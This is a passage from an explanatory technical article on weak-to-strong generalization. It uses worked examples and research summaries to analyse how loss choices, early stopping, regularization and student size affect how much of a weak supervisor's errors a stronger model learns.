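| 0.05 | 0.85 down | 0.46 down | 0.26 down |
| 0.45 | 0.45 down | 0.22 down | 0.02 down |
| 0.55 | 0.35 down | 0.18 down | 0.02 up |
| 0.95 | 0.05 up | 0.07 up | 0.26 up |

With reverse cross-entropy, the supervisor's low-confidence mistakes have almost no effect on the student, and its low-confidence correct labels don't make the student less confident. The method still depends on the supervisor being less confident where it is wrong.

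*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these losses on two reward-modelling datasets, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. The researchers used GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with 4,000 weak labels and one pass through the data. With GPT-2, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and datasets. Reverse cross-entropy did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12. On the harmlessness data, reverse cross-entropy also did better when the researchers added the confidence loss to both.

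The paper explains that forward KL makes the student match all the supervisor's probabilities, including unreliable small ones, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the supervisor's most confident predictions. This difference is clearest when there are many possible answers. The paper's tasks had only two, so a better explanation may be that reverse KL protects the student's own confident answers.

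Reverse KL is vulnerable to extremely confident mistakes, because its pull has no upper limit as *q* approaches zero. For the student in the table, reverse KL pulls harder than a hard label does under ordinary cross-entropy once the supervisor gives the true answer a probability below about 0.0004. If the label is completely hard, the reverse losses are infinite. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases, and that their results may not hold for larger models. They report accuracy but not error-copying rates, so it isn't clear whether the students copied fewer mistakes or kept more right answers.

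The research group EleutherAI tested other changes to the loss with a larger student, Llama 3 8B, supervised by a small Qwen model. Students trained on soft labels consistently outperformed their supervisor across 21 language datasets. Of the modified losses, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistently improving results further.

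## Stopping training early

During training, a student's accuracy can rise and then fall even as its answers keep getting closer to the weak labels. This happens when the student learns the task faster than it learns the supervisor's mistakes. If training stops at the right moment, the student has learned most of the task but few of the mistakes.

As described earlier, a linear student trained by gradient descent learns each pattern at its own rate. Let *s* be a pattern's strength, which measures how prominent it is in the student's features, and let *h* be the learning rate. Each step closes a fraction *hs* of the remaining gap to the supervisor's coefficient, so a student that starts at zero has learned this fraction of the coefficient after *t* steps:

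$$1-(1-hs)^t$$

Suppose *h* is 0.1 and the correct answer is simply a strong pattern (*s* = 1), with a coefficient of 1. The supervisor gets this right but mistakenly adds an unrelated weak pattern (*s* = 0.01) with a coefficient of 0.5. If both patterns have an average square of 1, the supervisor's squared error is 0.25. The student's progress looks like this:

| Steps | Task learned | Mistake learned | Student's squared error | Misfit with weak labels |
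|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.367 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% | 0.0006 | 0.226 |
| 500 | 100% | 39.4% | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.247 | 0.00001 |

The misfit falls throughout. The student's error reaches its lowest point after about 44 steps and then climbs back towards the supervisor's 0.25.

Early stopping does harm if we swap the patterns, so that the task is the weak pattern and the mistake is the strong one. After 50 steps the student has copied nearly all of the mistake and learned hardly any of the task, so its squared error is 1.15. Its error would be lower if it trained for 5,000 steps and ended up as a copy of its supervisor.

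### Accuracy curves from the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy on ground truth during training. In reward modelling, each student went through the data once. When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the pass.

When its accuracy on new inputs fell, the student had seen each example at most once, so it had had little chance to memorize particular labels. The fall therefore suggests that the student was learning some rule behind the supervisor's errors.

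To measure how much this hurt performance, the researchers compared the final student with the same student at the training step where it did best against ground truth. On the language tasks, where students went through the data twice, they also compared the final student with one stopped when its accuracy on held-out weak labels was highest.

| Task | Compared with | Gain in PGR from stopping at the best step |
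|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | End of training | about 5 points |
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping by weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps | Stopping by weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps, with confidence loss | Stopping by weak labels | about 5 points |

With the confidence loss, choosing a good stopping point mattered much less, presumably because the loss reduces the influence of labels that contradict the student's predictions.

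These gains may be slightly too high, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, because the best step's score is partly due to luck. Suppose ten versions of a student are all 75% accurate, and we test each on its own set of 1,000 questions. The highest score will be about 77% on average. If the supervisor and the strong ceiling are 20 points apart, those two extra points look like a 10-point gain in PGR. The actual overestimate was probably much smaller, since successive versions of one student answer the same test questions and mostly make the same mistakes.

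In reward modelling, stopping early added to the gains from another method. The researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the raters' choices. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, and also stopping at the best step brought it to about 30–40%.

The chess students trained on the weak labels for five passes with no early stopping. Some of those with much weaker supervisors finished less accurate than the same model without any fine-tuning.

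### Choosing the moment without ground truth

Burns and colleagues call using ground truth to decide when to stop "cheating", because a weak supervisor can't provide the correct answers. The usual substitute is to hold back some of the weak labels and stop when the student's agreement with them is highest. But the held-back labels contain the same systematic errors as the rest, so learning those errors raises the student's score.

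Take a supervisor that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and compare two moments in the student's training:

| Moment | Right answers kept | Mistakes copied | Student's accuracy | Agreement with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 90% | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| Later | 95% | 75% | 74% | 89% |

Using weak labels to decide when to stop training selects the later student, which is less accurate. Held-out weak labels still help guard against memorization, since memorized labels don't help the student predict new ones. This may be why stopping by weak labels recovered about 5 of the 15 available points on the language tasks.

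*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) reports that in many typical settings, accuracy on a noisy validation set is enough to stop training at nearly the best moment. This makes sense for random errors, which shrink the differences in measured accuracy between checkpoints without reversing them.

If the supervisor flips 20% of the labels at random, students that are 75% and 80% accurate score 65% and 68% against those labels, so the better student still scores higher. This holds only if the student's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, which stops being true when the student learns the supervisor's systematic errors.

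A small set of clean labels avoids this problem but adds sampling error. With 200 labels and a student that is 75% accurate, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{200}}\approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 points. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart, that is about 15 points of PGR, as much as the whole benefit of perfect stopping on the language tasks.

Comparing two versions of the student on the same 200 questions is more precise, because only the questions they answer differently matter. If they differ on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so 200 clean labels can reveal a fall of five points or more. Reliably detecting a fall of one point, which is 5 points of PGR in this example, would take about 4,000 labels. The clean questions also have to resemble the ones that matter. Easy questions are the easiest for people to check, and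 a student could keep doing well on those while learning the supervisor's errors on hard ones.

Stopping training early to limit the damage from wrong labels is an older idea than weak-to-strong training. By 2007, statisticians were analysing early stopping as a way to restrict what a model learns, and in 2020 Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak published a proof that it makes large networks robust to label noise. A related method from the same year, early-learning regularization, lets training continue but adds a term to the loss that keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions. Like the confidence loss, this term protects the model's early answers whether they are right or wrong.

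*How Does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) uses early stopping as the first half of a training procedure. The procedure trains a network on noisy labels, saves the version with the lowest error on a clean validation set, and continues training from that version using only the examples whose labels it classifies as safe.

Other methods need no validation set. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) bases the stopping point on how the model's predictions on the training set change. The linear example suggests why this could help. The student's answers change quickly at first, by about 0.1 per step, while it learns the task. After 50 steps the changes are less than a hundredth as large, because little remains except the slow learning of the mistake. This slowdown can be detected without knowing any correct answers, but it marks the right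 time to stop only if the student learns the task much faster than the mistakes. The method targets label noise, and good results there wouldn't show that it can handle a weak supervisor's systematic errors.

### Mistakes that the student learns too quickly

Burns and colleagues found very different training curves for the equally accurate sets of labels described earlier. When the labels came from a real weak model, students often improved for a while and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students often improved throughout training. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students overfit to them much faster than to the real weak model's errors.

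Even an ideal stopping rule helps little with such errors. Suppose that in the linear example both the task and the mistake have strength 1. The student then always learns the same fraction of each. Its squared error is lowest after about 15 steps, when it has learned 80% of both. That error is 0.20, only slightly better than the supervisor's 0.25. On a yes-or-no task, the student would do no better than the supervisor, because scaling down all of the supervisor's scores by the same factor does not change the answers.

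If future models can easily predict human errors, as Burns and colleagues expect, those errors could behave more like the long-prompt errors, and early stopping would help less than it did in 2023.

### A student that could copy everything

In several theories discussed earlier, the student improves because it can't represent some of its supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a student that can represent all of its supervisor's mistakes, so any improvement has to come from stopping early.

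Both models are networks with one hidden layer. The hidden units have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the weights that combine their outputs. The supervisor has a limited number of units and trains on unlimited ground truth, so its errors come entirely from its limited size. The student has an unlimited number of units and trains on unlimited weak labels. If it trained forever, it would copy the supervisor exactly.

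The student learns each pattern at its own rate, as in the linear example. For very small steps, the student has learned a fraction 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*) of a pattern by time *t*, where λ is the pattern's strength in the student's features.

Stopping early works here because the supervisor's errors fall mostly on weak patterns. Each of the supervisor's random units responds to a mixture of many patterns. Even if the correct function consists of a few strong patterns, the supervisor has to build it from these mixtures, so its output also contains small amounts of other patterns. Medvedev and colleagues prove that for a large enough supervisor, most of its error is in patterns that the student learns slowly.

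Let *L* be the supervisor's squared error, on a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. With standard (ReLU) hidden units, the ratio of a well-stopped student's error to *L* provably approaches zero as the supervisor grows, so PGR approaches 1. With an additional assumption about how the features behave, the student's error provably shrinks at least about as fast as *L*^1.49. In simulations with supervisors of 16 to 256 units and a student of 16,384 units, the best student's error was about 1.18 × *L*^1.85. According to this fit, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of about 0.017. In a simpler linear version, the student's error was close to *L*².

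They also prove that no stopping time can do much better than *L*². The supervisor in our linear example helps explain this limit. Its squared error was 0.25, but it could have lowered this to 0.20 by multiplying all its answers by 0.8, because this removes more error from its mistake than it adds by shrinking the correct pattern. An optimally trained supervisor therefore gives the correct pattern a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 1. A student that copies only this understated pattern still has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, which equals *L*².

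The general limit is slightly lower, because the correct function can contain several patterns:

$$\text{student's error}\;\ge\;\frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2}{4}\;\ge\;\frac34L^2$$

Training a chain of students, each on labels from the one before, doesn't escape the limit either, though the proven bound is weaker:

| Supervisor's squared error | Student's error is at least | Error after any chain of students is at least |
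|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

At least in this model, early stopping therefore can't produce a good student from a supervisor that has barely learned the task. This limit applies to squared error and doesn't carry over directly to accuracy. If the student above answered yes when its score was positive and no otherwise, it would be right every time despite its error of 0.04, because understating the correct pattern doesn't change the sign of the score.

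### Few labels and many labels

Medvedev and colleagues need early stopping because their student has unlimited labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* reports that when the number of labels is finite, whether early stopping is needed depends on that number. In that paper's model, described earlier, the supervisor can use only the easy signals in the inputs, while the student can also learn the hard ones.

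When labels are scarce, the student doesn't have to stop training early. It can fit every label, mainly by using the noise unique to each input, and still beat its supervisor if it has enough labels to also learn the hard signals.

When labels are abundant, the student learns the signals before it memorizes any noise. The paper proves that the student then reaches a point early in training where it gives the true answer on every training input, including those with wrong labels, and is almost perfect on new inputs. In the simulation with 20,000 labels, the student reached nearly 100% accuracy on new inputs while agreeing with only about 85% of its training labels, roughly the share that were correct. With further training, it fitted more of the labels and became less accurate on new inputs.

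The decline has a different explanation here than in the linear example. It depends on the cross-entropy loss changing the student more when it contradicts a label than when it already agrees. Of every 1,000 inputs in the simulation, about 300 had both kinds of signal and were nearly all labelled correctly, while another 300 had only hard signals and half of those were labelled wrongly. At first, the student is equally unsure about all of these inputs, so the 450 correct labels outweigh the 150 wrong ones and it learns what the hard signals mean.

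Suppose that later in training the student gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 on inputs with both signals and 0.90 on inputs with only hard ones. The 300 labels in the first group now pull upwards by only 0.01 each, or 3 in total. In the second group, the 150 correct labels pull upwards by 0.1 each, or 15, and the 150 wrong ones pull downwards by 0.9 each, or 135. The wrong labels now outweigh the correct ones, so the student starts to unlearn the hard signals. The paper observed the decline but did not prove it, and offers this imbalance as an intuition for why it happens.

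The researchers also tested the effect of the number of labels on real images. Each input was a pair of handwritten digits, both odd or both even, and the models had to say which. Dimming the digits from 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness made them the hard signals, and random noise filled the borders. Every student trained for 300 passes:

| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain |
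|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. But the students' accuracy had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points over only five runs at each size, so the evidence for the fall is weak. If the fall is real, collecting more weak labels makes it more important to stop at the right time.

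### How precise the timing has to be

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the student's error at every stopping time for the networks that Medvedev and colleagues studied. It splits the error into two parts. One part remains after averaging over supervisors with different random units, and it falls as the student learns the task. The other comes from the particular supervisor's random units, and it grows as the student copies them. The best time to stop is roughly when the two parts are equal.

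A pattern's degree measures how complicated it is. A pattern of degree 2 involves products of two of the input's numbers, and a pattern of degree 4 involves products of four. If each input consists of *d* numbers, the time to learn a pattern of degree *k* grows roughly as *d*^(*k*+1), so for *d* = 10 the student takes about 100 times as long to learn a pattern of degree 4 as one of degree 2. A supervisor with *d*^α units can learn patterns whose degree is below α, and most of its error is in patterns of about degree α.

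Suppose the correct function has degree 2 and α is 7. The formulas then give these results, ignoring constant factors:

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Training time, for *d* = 10 | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | About 1 (task not learned) |
| 2 | 1 | *L*² |
| 4 | 100 | *L*² |
| 6 | 10,000 | *L*^1.4 |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | *L* (no gain) |

The student can train 100 times longer than necessary and still get the full benefit, or 10,000 times longer and get some of it. This range of stopping times is so wide only because the supervisor's capacity is far above what the task requires. The range shrinks to nothing as α approaches the degree of the task.

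Choosing when to stop can be harder when a task has several parts. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the correct function is almost entirely of degree 2 but has a very small component of degree 4, and the supervisor can learn both. By the time the student has learned the small component, it has also copied the supervisor's degree-4 errors on the main part of the task. If it stops sooner, it misses the small component. If the supervisor's error is *L*, the student could reach an error of *L*² on either part alone, but only *L*^(5/3) on both together. When *L* is 0.001, that is about 0.00001 instead of 0.000001.

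In their other example, the supervisor is too small to learn the degree-4 component, so its labels leave that component out and the student can't learn it. The supervisor's overall error can still be low, because the component is small, but no stopping time lets the student improve on that error by more than a constant factor.

These calculations treat the student as infinitely wide and rely on an assumption about the random features, which Oliveira and Paquette support with simulations but don't prove. The student also has no pretraining, and its features never change. In a language model, pretraining largely determines which patterns the model learns quickly and which it learns slowly, so the width of the window would have to come from measured training curves like those of Burns and colleagues.

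## Limiting the student's capacity

Early stopping limits how long a student trains. An experimenter can instead limit what the student can fit, so that it can learn the task but not the supervisor's mistakes. The aim is to reduce the student's capacity (the range of functions it can fit in a given training run) without reducing its capability (what it can do). A smaller student would have less of both, so the methods below keep the large pretrained model and restrict how fine-tuning can change it.

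Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the labels keeps increasing it. This can also erode useful knowledge in a pretrained model, so one variant pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero.

Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so the student can't rely on one or two specialized units to fit a particular label.

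Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and adds a restricted update to them. Each layer's weights form a matrix, and LoRA builds the update to that matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an unrestricted update has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, while an update of rank 1, the lowest possible, has 8,192. Even so, rank-1 updates to 200 such matrices have 1.6 million adjustable numbers, far more than the number of weak labels in most experiments.

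Training only a final linear layer limits the student much more. A student with 4,096 frozen features has about that many coefficients to adjust, and it can copy only the part of the supervisor's error that those features can express, as the projection calculation showed earlier.

The experimenter can also supply fewer weak labels. The student can still represent the supervisor's function but has too little information to reconstruct it.

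### A penalty treats truth and error alike

Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, shows what such restrictions can and can't do. The student minimizes its average squared difference from the weak labels plus λ times the sum of its squared coefficients. If labels are plentiful and the patterns in the data are unrelated, the student keeps this fraction of whatever the supervisor's labels contain of a pattern with strength *s*:

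$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, the student keeps 91% (10/11) of a pattern with strength 10 and 9% (0.1/1.1) of a pattern with strength 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on whether the supervisor is right.

The supervisor in the early-stopping example gives the task its correct coefficient of 1 and adds an unrelated mistake with a coefficient of 0.5. If the task now has strength 10 and the mistake 0.1, the supervisor's squared error is still 0.25.

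| Penalty | Task kept | Mistake kept | Student's squared error | Misfit with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 0.207 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.010 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 0.250 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.826 | 1.076 |

A penalty of 1 removes nearly all of the error. If we swap the strengths, so that the mistake is the strong pattern, the same penalty raises the student's squared error to 1.03, four times the supervisor's. The method therefore helps only if the task depends mainly on strong patterns and the errors mainly on weak ones.

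The penalty is hard to choose because misfit rises with every increase (last column). An experimenter who tunes the penalty on held-out weak labels will therefore choose the smallest value. Early stopping has the same problem, and a sample of clean labels is again the obvious solution.

As with early stopping, squared error can be a misleading guide to accuracy on a yes-or-no task. With a penalty of 10, the student has the same squared error as its supervisor but would answer correctly far more often, because the penalty shrinks the mistake it copied a hundredfold and what it learned of the task only by half.

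### Making up for the supervisor's lack of regularization

Restrictions like these are called regularization. A supervisor can also have too little regularization and fit some of the noise in its own training labels. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) worked out when a student's penalty can make up for this. Their supervisor and student both use ridge regression, and the inputs vary equally in all directions.

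In this setting, the best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the label noise multiplied by the ratio of inputs to training examples. One simulation has 500 inputs, 2,000 training examples and a noise variance of 1, so the best penalty is 0.25.

On a scale where a model that always answers zero has a squared error of 1, the formulas give an error of 0.33 for a supervisor trained with no penalty. A student with a practically unlimited number of weak labels and a penalty of 1/3 multiplies all the supervisor's coefficients by 0.75, which lowers the error to 0.25. But the supervisor could have reached 0.24 with the best penalty.

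Moniri and Hassani prove that if the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, no penalty on the student lets it beat its supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is below that value, the outcome depends on the number of weak labels. With more labels than inputs, the student beats its supervisor under any sufficiently small penalty. With fewer labels than inputs, the student loses some of what the supervisor knew, and it beats the supervisor only if a further condition holds and its own penalty lies between two limits.

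In the example with unlimited labels, the whole gain comes from scaling down the supervisor's answers. On a yes-or-no task, this scaling would not correct any mistakes.

A more selective penalty can do better. Moniri and Hassani also analyse a student whose penalty is much lighter along one direction, which represents something the student learned in pretraining. The student can beat even a supervisor with the best penalty if that direction is close enough to the correct function. In their simulations, this happened when the two were well aligned and never when they were poorly aligned. Pretraining determines what is penalised lightly here, as pattern strength did in the table.

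They make a related point about students whose features change. Holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language requires vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to that language, and reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful everywhere. In their model of such a task, a supervisor that takes one training step learns only the easy skill. A student that learned the hard skill in pretraining can learn the easy one from a single step on the supervisor's labels without losing the hard one. Much more training on those labels could make it forget the hard skill, which is a reason to limit how far fine-tuning moves a model.

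### Too few labels to reproduce the supervisor

A student can beat its supervisor without any of these advantages. In the linear model by Zeinalpour and Najafi described at the start, the student has the same features and training rule as its supervisor, and no penalty. Its only limit is having fewer labels, *m*, than coefficients, *p*.

On average over random inputs, the student keeps part, but not all, of every pattern in the supervisor's function, and the fractions it keeps add up to *m*, the number of labels. With 400 patterns and 100 labels, the average fraction is 25%. The student keeps more than that of strong patterns and less of weak ones.

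The student therefore faces the same trade-off as in ridge regression, with the number of labels in place of the penalty. Too few labels leave out too much of the task, and too many let in the supervisor's error. Whether any number works depends on two further conditions:

- The supervisor has to have some error to lose. Here it comes from noisy training labels, and the supervisor also has fewer of them than coefficients.
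- The patterns have to differ in strength. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the *i*th pattern has strength *i*^(−α), so a larger α means a steeper decline.

For α between 1 and 2, they find that in very large problems the student wins whenever *m* is a fixed fraction of *p*, however small. For α between 2 and about 2.4, that fraction has to exceed a threshold. They also ran simulations with 400 coefficients and a supervisor trained on 200 examples:

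| α | Variance of the noise in the supervisor's labels | Numbers of weak labels with which the student won |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | About 18 or more |
| 1.8 | 2 | All |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | About 39 or more |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and about 30 or more |

In every row, the gain shrinks to zero as the number of labels approaches 400. The gap in the last row is not an accident of the simulation, since the theory also predicts it.

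Their second model gives the student more features than its supervisor. Either the number of weak labels or the number of features can then limit the student, and whichever is smaller does the filtering. One of their settings has 400 inputs, of which 20 carry the answer and vary much more than the rest, and a supervisor with 16 random features. According to their formulas, a student with 320 features outperforms the supervisor if it has between about 45 and 143 weak labels.

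With 200 labels, the student beats its supervisor if it has between about 26 and 94 features or more than about 430, but does worse than its supervisor in between. The shortage of features filters out the supervisor's error in the lower range, and the shortage of labels does so in the upper range. At around 200 features, the student has just enough coefficients to fit its labels, and its error is very large. Reducing a student's capacity can therefore make it worse, even when reducing it further would make it better.

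Having few weak labels helps only when nothing else filters out the supervisor's error. In the theory of shortcuts by Liu and colleagues, the student's features already exclude part of that error, so a shortage of labels only adds to the student's error. The added error roughly halves each time the number of labels doubles.

### Regularization in language models

Burns and colleagues tried several of these methods on their students in 2023, with little success. Stronger weight decay and dropout brought no significant improvement, and neither did LoRA at any rank they tried. Training a linear layer first and then the whole model, a method meant to protect pretrained features, did not help significantly either. The experiments were preliminary, and the researchers warn that they could have tuned each method better.

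They suggest that the null result arose because their students were already bad at imitating the supervisor's mistakes. Regularization could therefore matter more where a student fits weak labels well. In terms of the ridge example, pretraining may already have placed most of the supervisor's errors in weak patterns, which short training runs barely learn, so a penalty would have little error left to remove.

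They also froze the features of both models and trained only the last layers. The trends looked much like those from full fine-tuning, but accuracy was lower, so restricting the students this severely did not improve them.

More recent evidence suggests that regularization can increase copying. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that it loved cats, then had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the same model on 25,800 of these sequences and asked them to name their favourite animal. These students said "cat" 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after fine-tuning with rank-1 LoRA.

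Transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. To test whether the cause was regularization rather than something specific to LoRA, Feng and colleagues added weight penalties to a rank-256 student that had barely picked up the preference from 10,000 examples. With a well-chosen penalty, that student picked up the preference about as strongly as, or more strongly than, a rank-8 student with no penalty.

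The number of examples had the effect that Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory suggests. With 10,000 sequences, only the lowest-rank students acquired the preference. With 500,000, students of every rank did, and so did the fully fine-tuned student. At the higher ranks, 40 passes through the 10,000 sequences produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800 distinct ones.

The researchers suggest that the effect arises because regularization favours simple solutions. A student with plenty of capacity can fit a small set of sequences by memorizing each one. A restricted student is less able to do this, so it relies more on what the sequences have in common, and the simplest thing they have in common may be the preference of the model that wrote them. This hypothesis fits the ridge example, where a penalty preserves a mistake that lies in a strong pattern.

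Limiting the capacity of a weakly supervised student may suppress scattered errors, which the student has to memorize separately, but preserve errors that follow a simple rule. A student limited to a low-rank update might still learn to mislabel sarcastic reviews as its supervisor does, because one small change covers them all. If so, the method is least effective against systematic errors, which matter most.

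The evidence for this is indirect, though, because a love of cats isn't a wrong label and the two models started out identical, which makes this kind of transfer much easier. Feng and colleagues also picked the learning rate that produced the strongest preference at each rank, so their figures show how much transfer is possible, not how much is typical. When they instead used one learning rate for all ranks, as an earlier study had, students at the lowest ranks barely changed and transfer peaked at the middle ranks.

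An experiment on weak labels would need to fine-tune one pretrained model at several ranks, tune the learning rate separately for each rank, and measure the error-copying rate on new inputs. Each rank would also need its own control run on ground-truth labels.

### The cost of a lower ceiling

A restricted student may be unable to learn part of the task, which also lowers the best performance it can reach. The size of this loss varies. For classifying unsafe prompts, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found practically no difference between LoRA (84.5% accuracy) and full fine-tuning (84.1%) after tuning the learning rates. On two sets of difficult programming problems, *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found that rank-8 LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning, and suggests that the update was too small to absorb the new data.

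Freezing the features was costly in the 2023 probe experiment described earlier, where it lowered the ceiling from 82% to 72%. Suppose a supervisor scores 65% on such tasks, and compare two hypothetical students:

| Student | Accuracy | Its own ceiling | PGR with its own ceiling | PGR with the 82% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 70% | 72% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Full fine-tuning | 73% | 82% | 0.47 | 0.47 |

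The frozen student seems to recover far more of the gap when measured against its own ceiling, but it gets more questions wrong. The same thing happened in the image experiment described at the start.

When the ceiling is measured under a penalty, a student trained on the supervisor's labels may exceed it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* points out that a supervisor's errors can partly cancel the shrinkage that a penalty causes. Suppose the correct coefficient on the strong pattern is 1 and the supervisor overstates it as 1.1. A ridge student that shrinks the coefficient to 10/11 of its taught value learns exactly 1 from the supervisor but 0.91 from ground truth. It therefore does worse with correct labels than with wrong ones, and PGR comes out well above 1. Using the unrestricted model's ceiling for every student avoids both distortions.

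## Does copying grow with the student's capability?

The argument that it does has three steps:

1. A more capable student detects more patterns in its inputs, so it can predict more of its supervisor's errors.
2. Training rewards the student for predicting the labels, including the wrong ones.
3. A more capable student therefore learns to repeat more of the errors.

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 300 of 1,000 film reviews: 100 because they are long, 100 because they are sarcastic, and 100 because they praise the original novel rather than the film. A student that detects only length can't tell the other 200 from correctly labelled reviews, so it can learn only the first 100 mistakes. One that also detects sarcasm can learn 200, and one that can also tell what each sentence is about can learn all 300.

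Training rewards the student for predicting wrong labels, but the rest of the argument is less certain. A student can get better at detecting patterns in general without detecting the ones behind this supervisor's errors. Even a student that could learn an error may not learn it. The student that follows what each sentence is about is also better at telling whether the reviewer liked the film, so it can fit 700 of the labels without learning anything about the supervisor. Whether it then learns the exceptions depends on how long it trains and how easy they are to learn.

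### Larger students agreed less with their supervisors

The 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues are evidence against the idea that copying grows with capability. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did on the language tasks, in chess and in reward modelling. On the language tasks, the trend was especially strong for questions the supervisor got wrong. It also held when the researchers measured agreement using cross-entropy instead of comparing top answers.

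The researchers found this surprising because the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data.

The paper is inconsistent about early stopping. According to its discussion of this result, the students did not use it, but according to its appendix, the language runs stopped early based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. Early stopping probably doesn't explain the trend, because stopping when a student best predicts the weak labels should favour imitation, if anything. Agreement also fell with size in the chess and reward-modelling runs, which had no early stopping.

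The result may also seem to conflict with the finding that students far above their supervisors lose accuracy during training as they overfit to the weak labels. But overfitting is a change within one student, while the agreement result compares different students after training. Both can hold, as in this made-up example:

| Student | Supervisor's mistakes repeated early in training | Supervisor's mistakes repeated at the end |
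|---|---|---|
| Small | 68% | 70% |
| Large | 35% | 50% |

The large student's answers shift much further towards the supervisor's errors, but it still ends up making fewer of them because more of its answers were right to begin with.

### Repeating fewer mistakes while copying more

That head start makes the agreement result harder to interpret. A more accurate model makes fewer of the supervisor's mistakes on its own, so the error-copying rate *e* would tend to fall as students get larger, even if weak labels influenced them all equally. The copying that weak labels add is *e* − *e*₀, where *e*₀ is the rate for the same model trained on ground truth.

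On a two-answer task, we can relate this to PGR. If training on weak labels and training on ground truth preserve the same share of the supervisor's right answers, the two models differ in accuracy only because of the supervisor's mistakes. Then

$$e-e_0=\frac{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{student}}{1-w}=(1-\text{PGR})\,\frac{\text{strong ceiling}-w}{1-w}$$

where *w* is the supervisor's accuracy. A larger student usually has a higher ceiling, so the added copying can grow even while PGR improves. Here are two hypothetical students of a supervisor that is right 70% of the time:

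| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ceiling | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy after training on weak labels | 73% | 81% |
| PGR | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated after training on weak labels | 78% | 52% |
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated after training on ground truth | 55% | 15% |
| Copying added by weak labels | 23 points | 37 points |

The larger student looks better on accuracy, PGR and the raw error-copying rate, yet the weak labels taught it more of the supervisor's mistakes. (Both models keep 95% of the supervisor's right answers in this example.)

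The agreement figures that Burns and colleagues published are raw rates, so they don't show whether the added copying rose or fell with size. The baseline may also fall less steeply than in the example, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. The raw rate is still the one that matters to anyone who just wants right answers, because a student that repeats fewer mistakes is better whatever the reason. But the raw rate is weak evidence that capability makes a student less likely to learn its supervisor's errors.

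### The opposite trend in chess

PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell on the chess puzzles. With the smallest supervisors, making the student larger hardly changed how many puzzles it solved. Burns and colleagues say the accuracy curves may even show inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse.

Agreement with the supervisor fell in chess too, so the lower PGR doesn't mean that the larger students imitated more. Their PGR may be lower partly because a larger student usually has a higher ceiling, which lowers its PGR if it solves no more puzzles than a smaller one. The larger students may also have replaced some of the supervisor's bad moves with bad moves of their own.

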